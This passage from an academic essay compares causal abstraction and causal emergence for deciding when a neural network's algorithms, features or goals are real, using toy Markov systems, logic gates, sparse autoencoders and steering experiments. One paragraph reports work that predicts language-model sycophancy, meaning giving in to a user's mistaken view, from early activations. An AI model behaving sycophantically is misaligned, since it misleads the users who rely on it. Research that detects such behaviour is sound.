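A realist who wants to say that a network implements a single algorithm still needs a reason to privilege one kind of map, and the best reasons come from the network itself. If the next layer can read a variable directly, the network can use that variable without any extra computation from the map. This favours linear maps in most current networks, but a network that stores information in the magnitude of a vector would need a nonlinear map.

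Researchers can also avoid choosing between algorithms by making a weaker claim. Because IIA checks only final answers, Muratore and Mathis don't specify an algorithm. Their method requires only a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce. In one task, a multiple-choice question has options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. If a swap replaces the position of the correct option with that from a question whose fourth option is correct, the model should answer A. On a standard benchmark, the method performed about as well as one trained on the usual labelled pairs of inputs. Success on the multiple-choice task shows that some activations carry the position and affect the answer, but not how the model found the position.

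*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks use the same algorithm without trying to identify it. Sun and Toneva treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply this definition, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether each variant's activations are more similar to its original's or to the other network's. If the two networks share an algorithm, variants should be closer to their original about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If variants are always closer to their original, the score is 0.

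They tested this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that used the same algorithm had high scores. The four algorithms based on sorting had an average score of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the two based on counting. On the naming task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the two families solve the task differently.

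The method still depends on a choice of map, because it measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's. The definition of equivalence also needs to restrict which maps are allowed. If every invertible map were allowed, any network that met the theorem's assumptions would implement all six algorithms, so sorting and counting would be the same algorithm.

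## The two tests applied to the same systems

A grouping of states passes the causal emergence test if it makes causes stronger, and the causal abstraction test if the grouped model correctly predicts the effects of interventions. A grouping can pass both tests, only one, or neither, and systems with four states are enough to show every outcome.

To run both tests on a transition matrix, we need a version of the consistency equation for transition matrices. Setting a microstate and then translating the next state into a macrostate must give the same probabilities as setting the corresponding macrostate. This holds when all the microstates in a group have the same total probability of leading to any given group, a condition called strong lumpability. To check it, we add up each row's probabilities group by group and compare the totals for rows in the same group.

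### Four outcomes

The examples use three systems:

- In the noisy system from earlier, states 1 to 3 lead to one another and to themselves at random, and state 4 always leads to itself.
- In the cycle, 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1, always with certainty.
- The leaking system is the noisy system with one change. State 3 leads to state 4 with probability 0.1, and to each of states 1 to 3 with probability 0.3.

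| System | Groups | EI, micro to macro | CP, micro to macro | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | {1, 2, 3} and {4} | 0.81 to 1 | 0.41 to 1 | Yes |
| Cycle | {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | Yes |
| Leaking | {1, 2, 3} and {4} | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.89 | No |
| Cycle | {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 2 to 0 | 1 to 0 | No |

In the cycle, odd states always lead to even ones and even states to odd ones, so grouping the states by odd and even is consistent. EI falls because two macrostates can carry at most 1 bit. CP stays at 1 because each cause already led with certainty to a different effect.

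Grouping the cycle into {1, 2} and {3, 4} fails both tests. State 1 leads to a state in its own group, while state 2 leads to the other group. On average, each group leads to itself half the time, so knowing the present group doesn't help predict the next one.

In the leaking system, the average row is (0.242, 0.242, 0.242, 0.275), with an entropy of 1.998 bits. The four rows have entropies of 1.585, 1.585, 1.895 and 0, which average 1.266, so EI is 0.73 bits. The macroscale groups states 1 to 3 as A and treats state 4 as B. Averaged over A's three microstates, the probability that A leads to B is 0.1 / 3, or about 0.033. The macroscale's average row has an entropy of 0.999 bits, and its two rows have entropies that average 0.105, so EI is 0.89 bits. No other grouping scores higher, so the first version of causal emergence would select this one.

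Yet the macroscale's prediction is wrong for all three microstates. If an experimenter carries out do(A) by setting state 1 or 2, the system always stays in A at the next step. If the experimenter sets state 3, the system moves to B one time in ten.

### Ambiguous interventions

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to macroscales of this kind because interventions on them are ambiguous. Hoel's rule of averaging over the microstates gives do(A) a definite meaning, but an experimenter who sets A need not choose state 3 a third of the time. One of the reviewers whose reports appear with the paper agrees that the choice of rule is arbitrary.

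The same reviewer points out that averaging isn't always a problem. A drug trial's average result is useful even when patients respond differently to the drug. Averaging becomes a problem when one label covers different treatments, because causal models assume that a cause's effect doesn't depend on how the cause was set. Total cholesterol and A in the leaking system both violate this assumption.

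Another reviewer doubted that cholesterol was a good example. If LDL and HDL have opposite effects, combining them should reduce causal strength, so a search for strong causes should not select the combination. The leaking system supports this only when the ambiguity is large. With a leak of 0.5 instead of 0.1, grouping states 1 to 3 lowers EI from 0.70 to 0.65 bits. With a leak of 0.4, EI still rises slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70.

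CP, the score in the revised theory, tolerates much more ambiguity because it doesn't count the loss of size. With a leak of 0.5, grouping still raises CP from 0.35 to 0.65, a large gain, even though setting A could mean either that the system certainly stays in A or that it leaves half the time.

Averaging can even favour merging states that differ. In the original leaking system, states 1 and 2 behave identically and state 3 does not. Merging 1 with 2 raises CP from 0.37 to 0.50, but merging 1 with 3 raises it to 0.53. The second merger scores higher because averaging halves the leak, from 0.1 for state 3 alone to 0.05 for the pair.

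### Skipping a step

Eberhardt and Lee also object that marginalising and abstracting don't commute. Marginalising here means leaving out intermediate times, for instance by modelling only every second step, and abstracting means grouping states (coarse-graining). If they're right, the macroscale causal relations depend on whether the modeller drops the intermediate steps before or after grouping the states.

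The cycle grouped into {1, 2} and {3, 4} is an extreme case. If we coarse-grain first, both groups are equally likely after one step and after two, so EI is 0. If we first skip a step, 1 leads to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 2. After coarse-graining, each group always leads to the other, so EI is 1 bit. Depending on the order, we would conclude either that the groups have no influence on what happens two steps later or that they determine it completely.

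Hoel's theory wouldn't select that grouping, because it has lower EI than the microscale. But the problem also occurs with groupings that raise EI. Suppose state 3 leads to states 1 and 2 with probability 0.4 each, and to itself and state 4 with probability 0.1 each. Grouping states 1 to 3 then raises EI from 0.76 to 0.89 bits. The probability of moving from A to B within two steps is 6.6% if we coarse-grain first, and 5.9% if we skip a step first. The first figure is too high because coarse-graining first treats a system still in A as being in state 3 a third of the time, when it is actually there less often.

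One objection can apply without the other. In the original leaking system, both orders give 6.6%, because a system that stays in A for one step is equally likely to be in any of A's three states, wherever it started. The macroscale is wrong only about the first step after someone sets a particular microstate. A researcher who watched the groups without intervening could find the macroscale's predictions accurate and never notice the ambiguity.

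### How far the revised theory meets the objection

In causal emergence 2.0, Hoel discards any grouping that fails his five-step check with imaginary walkers. The leaking system fails at the first step because a walker in state 1 has no chance of reaching B, but the macroscale gives it a chance of 0.033.

This check is as strict as the consistency equation. If there is no difference after one step from any microstate, all the microstates in a group have the same total probability of leading to each group, which is strong lumpability. The later steps then match too. For the groupings that pass, do(A) has the same macroscale effect however it is carried out, and coarse-graining and skipping steps can be done in either order. In the leaking system, the best grouping that passes merges only states 1 and 2, so CP rises to 0.50 instead of 0.89.

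Earlier work on causal emergence used a weaker check that compared only long-run distributions. The leaking system would pass it, because the microscale always ends up in state 4 and the macroscale in B.

Jansma and Hoel dropped the check when they extended the theory to all groupings, because they found that it "did not significantly alter" their results. Here, however, the check reduces the contribution of grouping states 1 to 3 to the hierarchy from 0.36, about as much as the microscale contributes, to zero. Their finding may be true of the systems they studied, but it doesn't justify leaving out the check in general.

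An exact check is also too strict in practice. A leak of one in a million would disqualify the grouping, so few macroscales estimated from real data would pass. Approximate causal abstraction handles this by measuring the size of the error, and researchers could add a similar tolerance to causal emergence. This would bring back some ambiguity, but they could report how much.

Consistency also leaves part of the objection unanswered. It ensures that the method of setting A doesn't matter, but it doesn't determine how often to set A and how often to set B. *Causal Emergence* attributes the theory's problems partly to a maximum entropy distribution "extraneous to the system under investigation". This is the uniform distribution over interventions, which the revised theory still recommends.

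### When a correct description adds nothing

In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel argues that testing for consistency or lumpability only identifies macroscales that are "appropriate compressions" of their microscales. It doesn't show that those macroscales contribute anything to how the system works.

When the cycle is grouped by odd and even, for example, the macroscale predicts every intervention correctly but adds nothing to CP, because the microscale already had the strongest possible causes. An even simpler example works for every system. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that putting all the microstates into a single group satisfies consistency. The macroscale then correctly predicts that the system will remain in its only state.

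The second example shows that consistency alone is too weak a test. The first is less damaging, because the odd-even model still describes a causal relationship. Setting an odd state makes the next state even, whichever odd state one chooses. By List and Menzies' definition, being odd makes the difference to whether the next state is even, while being in state 1 does not, since state 3 has the same result. Although the model is a compression, it preserves the distinction that matters causally.

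### What each account starts from

Researchers who use causal abstraction start with a proposed high-level model. They may search for where the network stores the model's variables, but they don't usually search for the model itself. Researchers who use causal emergence start with the complete transition matrix and search the possible groupings of its states.

A search can find levels that nobody had thought of, but it requires far more information than testing a proposed algorithm. A system of only 20 on/off units has about a million states, so its transition matrix has about a trillion entries, and the number of groupings is much larger. To test a proposed algorithm, researchers need only the network and a sample of interventions, so they have been able to apply the method to language models with billions of parameters, but they can test only the algorithms that someone proposes.

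The two accounts also use different interventions. Calculations of causal emergence normally set every state at a given scale equally often, while the interchange interventions used in causal abstraction copy activations that real inputs produce. Suppose every input puts the leaking system into state 1 or 2. Swapping between these states never changes which group comes next, so interchange interventions would support grouping states 1 to 3 without revealing the leak from state 3. Uniform interventions include state 3, but EI then averages its leak with the transitions from states 1 and 2.

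Uniform interventions have the opposite weakness, because they include states the system may never reach. Suppose no input puts the noisy system into state 4. If we set only states 1 to 3, EI is 0 at both levels, because every intervention has the same effect. The gain from 0.81 to 1 bit therefore depends on setting the system to a state it never reaches in use. Whether to include that intervention depends on the question, since an engineer may want to know what would happen if a fault put the system into state 4.

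The accounts differ in how they treat several successful levels. Causal abstraction accepts all of them, and causal emergence 2.0 scores what each contributes. Neither follows IIT's exclusion postulate, under which only one grain exists. In the noisy system, six of the 15 groupings are consistent, including the one with a single group. The other five consistent groupings are the same five that contribute positively in Jansma and Hoel's analysis, so the two accounts almost agree. In the cycle, they disagree about the odd-even grouping, which is consistent but contributes nothing.

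### Causal closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, propose a test that doesn't require a measure of causal strength. They begin with a computer that runs the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b but not on details of the hardware, such as the spin of the electrons in its transistors. They ask when a natural system has a level that is independent of its details in the same way.

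Their test compares two ways of sorting a system's past:

1. Put two microscale histories in the same class if they give the same forecast of the macroscale's future.
2. Put two macroscale histories in the same class if they give the same forecast of the macroscale's future.
3. Check whether the two sets of classes correspond one to one.

If they do, the macroscale is causally closed, meaning that every microscale difference that matters for the macroscale's future is also visible in the macroscale's past. Rosas and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the microscale's history provides no more information about the macroscale's future than the macroscale's own history does.

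The odd/even grouping of the cycle passes the test. Grouping states 1 to 3 of the leaking system fails, because what happens next depends on whether the system is in state 3, and that can't be determined from the history of the groups.

The cycle grouped into {1, 2} and {3, 4} failed both earlier tests, but it is causally closed. The groups follow the pattern A, A, B, B, so the two most recent groups always identify the exact microstate. Two As in a row, for example, mean that the system is in state 2 and that B comes next. Causal closure allows predictions to draw on the macroscale's earlier groups, whereas the consistency test above used only the present group. Someone who sets the present group to A without controlling the step before still can't tell which group will follow.

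Closure can also hold for trivial reasons. If one part of a system is pure noise, nothing can predict its future, so its own past does as well as anything else and the part is causally closed. Two exact copies of one process also count as two closed levels. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare the classes of histories at each level. Pure noise has only one class, as does a description that puts all states into a single group, so neither counts as performing a computation. The two copies have matching classes, so they count as performing the same computation.

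This comparison gives almost the opposite result to causal emergence on the four-state systems. In the noisy system, states 1 to 3 give the same forecast, so the microscale has two classes of history, the same as the macroscale. Both levels therefore perform the same computation, even though CP rises by 0.59. In the cycle, the microscale has four classes and the odd-even level has two, so they perform different computations, even though CP doesn't rise.

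Causal closure therefore excludes the trivial descriptions that Hoel complains about, without requiring a gain. Like causal abstraction, it allows many levels and doesn't rank them. But its link to interventions is weaker. Rosas and colleagues say it guarantees what would happen under interventions only if researchers observe the whole system, and that otherwise it supports only claims about prediction.

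### Combining accuracy with causal strength

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, keep EI as the goal but add a requirement of accuracy. They train neural networks to do three things:

1. Compress the present microstate into a macrostate.
2. Predict the next macrostate.
3. Expand this prediction into a predicted microstate.

The training maximises the EI of the second network while keeping the difference between the predicted and actual microstates below a chosen limit. Without the limit, the first network could turn every microstate into the same macrostate, while the second copied its input. The second network would then have a high EI, because EI is calculated over a full range of input macrostates, but it would not describe the data.

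In one test, Yang and colleagues simulated an epidemic with two macro variables, the proportions of healthy and infected people. They copied each proportion and added noise to produce four micro variables. Their method recovered the epidemic's dynamics and predicted better than the alternatives when the training data left out part of the range. They also applied the method to brain scans of 830 people watching a film and found a one-dimensional macroscale.

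In their 2023 preprint, Yang and colleagues say that the accuracy limit also addresses Eberhardt and Lee's two objections. The four-state systems suggest that it does so only in part, because predicting the microscale accurately is a different requirement from predicting the macroscale consistently. In the leaking system, the macroscale predicts the probability of each next microstate to within 0.07, so it would pass a moderately strict limit despite the ambiguity. In the cycle, the odd-even model doesn't determine whether state 2 or state 4 comes next, so its probabilities are wrong by 0.5 and it would fail, even though it is perfectly consistent.

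Liu and Zhang separate these requirements. They use category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to define emergence without choosing a particular measure. A coarse-graining produces emergence if it meets three conditions:

- It is admissible, meaning that it preserves whatever structure the researcher requires.
- It is nontrivial, so it does more than rename things.
- It improves a chosen attribute, such as EI.

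If we require exact consistency and choose EI or CP as the attribute, only the noisy system among our four cases qualifies as emergent. The odd-even grouping of the cycle doesn't improve the attribute, the leaking system isn't admissible, and the other grouping of the cycle fails on both counts. Liu and Zhang also allow approximate consistency, measured by the largest difference between the two routes in the consistency equation. For the leaking system, this difference is 0.1 − 0.033 = 0.067, so the grouping counts as emergent with a tolerance of 0.1 but not with a tolerance of 0.05.

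Simplification alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. Merging each community into a single node reduced two networks from 450 nodes to nine. In the first, the share of possible connections that were present rose from 2% to 75%. In the second, whose communities formed a ring, it fell from 32% to 25%.

The framework doesn't settle which attribute or which form of admissibility is right. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that a claim of emergence may merely restate that a preferred description scores better on a preferred measure. They recommend justifying these choices before looking for a favourable coarse-graining. That would also be a sensible rule for causal emergence, where whether a gain exists can depend on the choice between EI and CP.

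### Rivals or different questions

Causal emergence and causal abstraction mostly answer different questions. Consistency shows whether a macroscale is true of a system, and a gain in CP shows whether the macroscale's causes are stronger than the microscale's. Researchers can use both, but they should check consistency first. The leaking system's CP of 0.89 comes from an averaged model that wrongly predicts what happens when someone sets a microstate, so it is weak evidence about causal strength in the system itself.

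The accounts become rivals when their supporters use them to decide which levels are real. On Hoel's view, a consistent macroscale without a gain over the microscale is only a compression. In a computer that never erases information, each complete state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to. Its microscale therefore has a CP of 1, and no description of its software can score higher. Yet if the computer runs the command c = a + b, changing a still changes c, just as on an ordinary computer. If the command describes a real causal relationship on the ordinary computer, it is hard to see why it would not on this one.

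This suggests that a level can contain real causes without a gain in CP. A gain indicates that the microscale includes noise or distinctions that make no difference to what happens next. This information is useful for choosing between several consistent levels.

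## What would make a network's features real

In the hand-built same-or-different network, the first two hidden units are equal exactly when the two items in the first pair are the same. These units seem to represent the feature "first pair same". Causal abstraction tests this by swapping in the units' values from another input and checking whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal emergence instead requires that describing the units by the feature, rather than by their exact values, strengthens their causal relations. Many philosophers would add that a representation must be capable of error.

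### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

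She treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition, and proposes a test for each. Activations carry information about a property if a probe can recover the property from them on new inputs. To test for use, researchers alter the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, then check whether the network does worse at its task.

The alteration must leave other properties alone. Suppose researchers remove the information about which nouns are plural from BERT's activations as it fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and BERT no longer gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". This could mean that BERT uses the information, or that the alteration also scrambled how the activations encode the sentence's grammar. Harding therefore requires probes for other properties to give roughly the same results after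 the alteration as before it.

The third test is whether the network makes errors that researchers can correct. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift the activations until probes classify the word as a noun. If this also corrects BERT's answer, the researcher was probably right. This differs from a case in which the activations carry no information about parts of speech.

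The two hidden units meet all three conditions. They carry the information, the output depends on it, and they can misrepresent the first pair. If the first pair is different and the second is the same, setting both units to 0 makes them represent the first pair as the same, so the network wrongly answers "alike".

A successful interchange intervention is evidence for the first two conditions, since a swap normally has the predicted effect only if the activations carry the property and later layers use it. The third condition is harder to establish. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the same-or-different algorithm except on one pair of different items, which puts it in the state that identical items normally produce. We would say that the network misrepresents this pair. But an algorithm whose variable means "the same, or this particular pair" matches the network perfectly,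 and judged against that algorithm, the network makes no mistake. If we always preferred the closest match, no network would misrepresent anything. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

Harding treats representation as relative to a task, which provides a standard for wrong answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general. It also drops the third condition, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. For trained networks, the loss of generality seems worth accepting, because without a task nothing distinguishes a network that wrongly classifies one pair as the same from one that correctly detects a slightly odd property.

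### Two logic gates

Causal emergence can give a different answer from causal abstraction even for a single logic gate. An AND gate is on only when both of its inputs are on. A same-or-different gate is on when its two inputs are equal. For each gate, we can group the four possible inputs by the output they produce:

| Gate | Groups | EI with four inputs | EI with two groups | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
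| AND | {00, 01, 10} and {11} | 0.81 | 1 | Yes |
| Same-or-different | {00, 11} and {01, 10} | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Neither gate is noisy, so its EI is the entropy of its output. The AND gate is on for one input in four, which gives 0.81 bits. Choosing the two groups equally often turns it on half the time, and EI rises to 1 bit. The same-or-different gate is already on half the time, so grouping can't raise its EI. Both "both on" and "same" pass the causal abstraction test, because all the inputs in a group give the same output, but only "both on" yields a gain under the first version of causal emergence.

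This doesn't make sameness any less real. The second gate has overlapping effects too, since 00 and 11 produce the same output, but the overlap is evenly balanced and so doesn't lower EI. For any noiseless gate with k possible outputs, grouping the inputs by output raises EI by:

Gain = log₂ k − H(output)

The gain therefore measures only how unevenly the inputs are divided among the outputs. A gate that is on only when all ten of its inputs are on has an EI of 0.01 bits, and grouping the inputs raises this to 1 bit. A gate that is on when an even number of its ten inputs are on gains nothing from grouping, even though changing any one input always changes its output.

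The revised theory's score, CP, could change this result. CP divides EI by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, but a gate has four possible inputs and two possible outputs. If n is the number of outputs, the scores equal the EI values in the table. If n is the number of inputs, grouping raises CP from 0.41 to 1 for the AND gate and from 0.5 to 1 for the same-or-different gate, so grouping by sameness also produces a gain.

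Whether a feature strengthens causation also depends on where we intervene. In the hand-built network, the four possible first pairs produce only three states of the first two hidden units: (0, 0) when the items are the same, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) when they differ. If we hold the second pair fixed and set these three states equally often, their EI on the answer is 0.92 bits, and grouping them into "same" and "different" raises it to 1 bit. If we intervene on the inputs instead, setting the four first pairs equally often, EI is 1 bit both before and after grouping.

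### EI in trained networks

Once training has fixed a network's weights, the same input always produces the same activations. Language models often choose their next word at random, but the network calculates the probabilities deterministically. Coarse-graining therefore has no noise to remove, and any gain in causal strength must come from reducing the overlap between the effects of different states.

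How much the effects of different inputs overlap depends on what counts as an effect. Many inputs lead to the same final answer, so their effects overlap if the answer is the effect. But if the effect is the network's complete activations, there is no overlap when every input produces different activations, as Sutter and colleagues proved for untrained transformers. In that case, no grouping of the inputs can raise effective information (EI).

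Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, measured EI between the layers of small networks. They set all the units in a layer to independent random values ten million times, divided the activations into a limited number of ranges, or bins, and calculated the mutual information between that layer and the next.

For a single connection, effective information (EI) was highest at a moderate weight, about 2.7 for a sigmoid unit, whose output levels off near 0 and 1. If the weight is much smaller, changing the input barely changes the output. If it is much larger, most outputs end up close to 0 or 1. A network's largest weights are therefore not necessarily its strongest causes.

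Mattsson and colleagues then trained networks to classify irises and handwritten digits, with three runs of each. EI changed most when the error was falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once the networks began to overfit. To keep the calculation manageable, they shrank the digit images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5, used only five of the ten digits, and gave each hidden layer six units. They didn't group any units, so they measured causal strength at only one scale and didn't test for causal emergence.

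Little work of this kind has followed. The method by Yang and colleagues uses neural networks to analyse other systems rather than analysing the networks themselves.

*Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) did study a network's own activity, but with a different measure of emergence. The network has 500 randomly connected units and a trained layer that compresses their activity into ten numbers. The measure is how well this compressed activity predicts its own future, minus the sum of how well each unit alone predicts that future. A positive value would indicate emergence. The value was negative throughout, as is typical of large networks, because the sum counts information shared by many units more than once. Rajpal and Goodman therefore interpret only changes in the value. It fell early in training and then rose, but it didn't recover in control networks with scrambled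 or mismatched targets. This suggests that learning the task made the compressed activity better at predicting itself. It doesn't show that this activity has more causal strength than all the units together.

Several obstacles prevent researchers from applying EI to large networks, including the fact that activations are continuous. A noiseless layer with infinite precision could transmit an unlimited number of bits, so EI has a definite value only after researchers choose how to bin the activations. In the 2020 study, the number of bins changed the size of EI, though not the overall shape of its curves. Calculating EI also requires a uniform distribution over activations, which needs an upper limit that ReLU units don't have.

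The number of states is another obstacle. Six units with eight bins each have 262,144 joint states, and a layer of 4,096 units has about 10¹²³³, even with only two bins per unit. The number of ways to group the states grows faster still. Six on/off units have only 64 joint states, but these can be grouped in more than 10⁶⁰ ways. A faster search wouldn't be enough, because maximising EI doesn't check for consistency, as Liu and Zhang point out.

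### Sparse autoencoders and the size of a feature

Researchers often look for features in language models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few of those directions. Each direction is called a latent, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it. Some hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features.

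Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B.

They first added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some latents made the approximation more accurate because they added information the smaller SAE lacked. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Other latents made the approximation worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had, often in finer detail. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger SAE.

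Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and use a single latent for a blue square. Training favours combined latents because it penalises an SAE for using many latents at once.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions the first had learned. The second SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many latents may contain more than these parts.

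The results show that SAE latents are not fixed units, but networks may still have such units. SAEs learn to approximate activations using few latents, which is not a test of what is real under either causal abstraction or causal emergence. Under causal abstraction, "blue square" could be as valid as "blue" and "square" together, if interventions on each had the predicted effects. Causal emergence could in principle be used to compare dictionaries by how much each adds to CP, but no one appears to have published an attempt to do this for a language model. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

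### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

If a feature is part of how a network solves a task, it should help predict when the network will succeed on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly using the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used distributed alignment search to locate the variables of algorithms from earlier research in the network.

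Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. The new input is the source, and the bases are several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. The more often the model then gives the answers the algorithm predicts, the more likely its original answer to the new input was correct.

They compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the scores for judging whether a price lies within a range and for completing sentences with the right name:

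| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency format | Names, familiar | Names, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe was the best method on familiar prices but did much worse when the currency format changed. It had presumably relied on activations that correlated with correct answers without helping to produce them. Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of ten unfamiliar versions of the tasks.

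The advantage was smaller when researchers knew less about how the model worked. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to algebra, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the model's confidence. The only known algorithm for MMLU describes how the model handles the multiple-choice format, but not how it knows the subject matter.

Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally better predicted the model's success on unfamiliar inputs, but some variables in early layers had a high IIA and predicted it poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Such a variable can still be a real cause of the answer. A variable's ability to predict success on unfamiliar inputs is therefore better evidence that it is a central part of the model's method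 than that it is real.

### Macrostates of a language model

In research on language models, "emergence" often refers to a sudden improvement in ability as models grow. For instance, accuracy at three-digit addition was 8% in a model with 13 billion parameters and 80% in one with 175 billion. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that calling such a jump emergence also requires evidence of a new coarse-grained description of the network's internals that predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details.

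Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, looked for a description of this kind. Their method, RET, takes a middle layer's activations for all the text so far and compresses them into a macrostate of 128 numbers. A second network learns to predict the next macrostate from the current one alone. The aim is that adding the full activations would improve this prediction very little, a condition close to causal closure as Rosas and colleagues define it.

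In every combination of model and dataset tested, RET's macrostates predicted their own next state better than raw activations or SAE latents did. This result could be trivial, because any summary that hardly changes is easy to predict. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore gave a small Pythia model texts that switched abruptly between scenes, such as from a football match to a rainstorm. The macrostates stayed similar within each scene and changed sharply when the scene switched. A moving average of the activations was just as smooth but blurred the changes.

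They also sorted the macrostates of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, into 12 groups as it solved mathematics problems. The groups appeared to follow phases of the work, such as setting up a problem, manipulating symbols and checking a result. To test this, one language model described the course of each solution from its text, and another described it from the sequence of groups alone. Other models then rated how well the two descriptions matched. RET scored 5.7 out of 10, compared with 3.5 for an ordinary SAE. Since language models also named the groups, these scores are only a rough measure of what the macrostates mean.

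Steering provides causal evidence. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one at a time. Ustaomeroglu and Qu nudged its activations towards a cluster of macrostates labelled "known formula retrieval", and it used the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead. For the numbers from 1 to 61, the model always used the formula, and they couldn't steer it into adding one at a time. In a larger test, they steered towards a cluster associated with resolving ambiguity. The expected behaviour appeared on 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 when steering with an SAE.

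These results come closest to meeting Harding's first two conditions, since the macrostates carry information about what the model is doing and changing them affects what it does next. But steering is a looser test than an interchange intervention, because the predicted result is a kind of behaviour rather than a particular answer. The main experiments also measure how well macrostates predict themselves, not their EI, so they don't show whether the macrostates have stronger causal relations than the activations.

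The best macrostates also depended on the behaviour of interest. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to predict from the first 5–10% of a response whether the model would be sycophantic, that is, give in to a user's mistaken or opposing view. The original macrostates predicted this better than chance, but macrostates trained partly on examples labelled for sycophancy did much better. They compare this to physics, where studying a material's flow requires different macroscopic variables from studying its elasticity.

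## What would make a network's goal real

Suppose an agent in a maze nearly always ends up at a piece of cheese. If we say that reaching the cheese is its goal, we could mean any of these:

- It behaves as if it had that goal.
- Some state inside it represents the goal.
- That state causes its choices.

An agent could behave this way without containing any such state. It could also contain a state that represents the cheese but doesn't affect where the agent goes.

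### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's work is the usual starting point for discussing systems that behave as if they had goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three ways of explaining a system. Under the physical stance, a thermostat is a strip of metal that bends. Under the design stance, it is a device for switching on a heater. Under the intentional stance, it wants the room to be warm and believes that the room is cold.

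For Dennett, the intentional stance is justified when it helps us predict what a system does. It adds little for a thermostat, but we can predict an agent's route through thousands of different mazes by assuming that it wants the cheese. The agent's behaviour is therefore a real pattern in Dennett's sense, though the pattern need not correspond to any single state inside the agent.

Behaviour alone therefore can't settle the other two claims. If the cheese is always in the top right corner, an agent that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner behave identically. Moving the cheese distinguishes them but doesn't show how either one works internally. An agent might simply store the correct move for every maze it could meet, with no internal state representing its target.

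### A target with two values

To apply causal abstraction, we can start with a high-level model of the agent that has a variable, Target, whose value is either "cheese" or "corner". In this model, the agent takes the turn that leads to the target at each fork. We can use interchange interventions on the activations that might hold Target to test whether the network implements this model.

In the source run, the agent is heading for the cheese, which is straight ahead. In the base run, it is at the same fork in a different maze. There it is heading for the corner, which is to the left, and the cheese is to the right.

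| What the copied activations hold | Where the agent goes in the base run |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects its choice | Left |
| The next move, or the target's position | Straight ahead |
| Which object is the target | Right |

The result supports the model only if the agent turns right. The swap must also redirect the agent in mazes that were not used to find the activations, since a flexible alignment map could memorise the ones that were.

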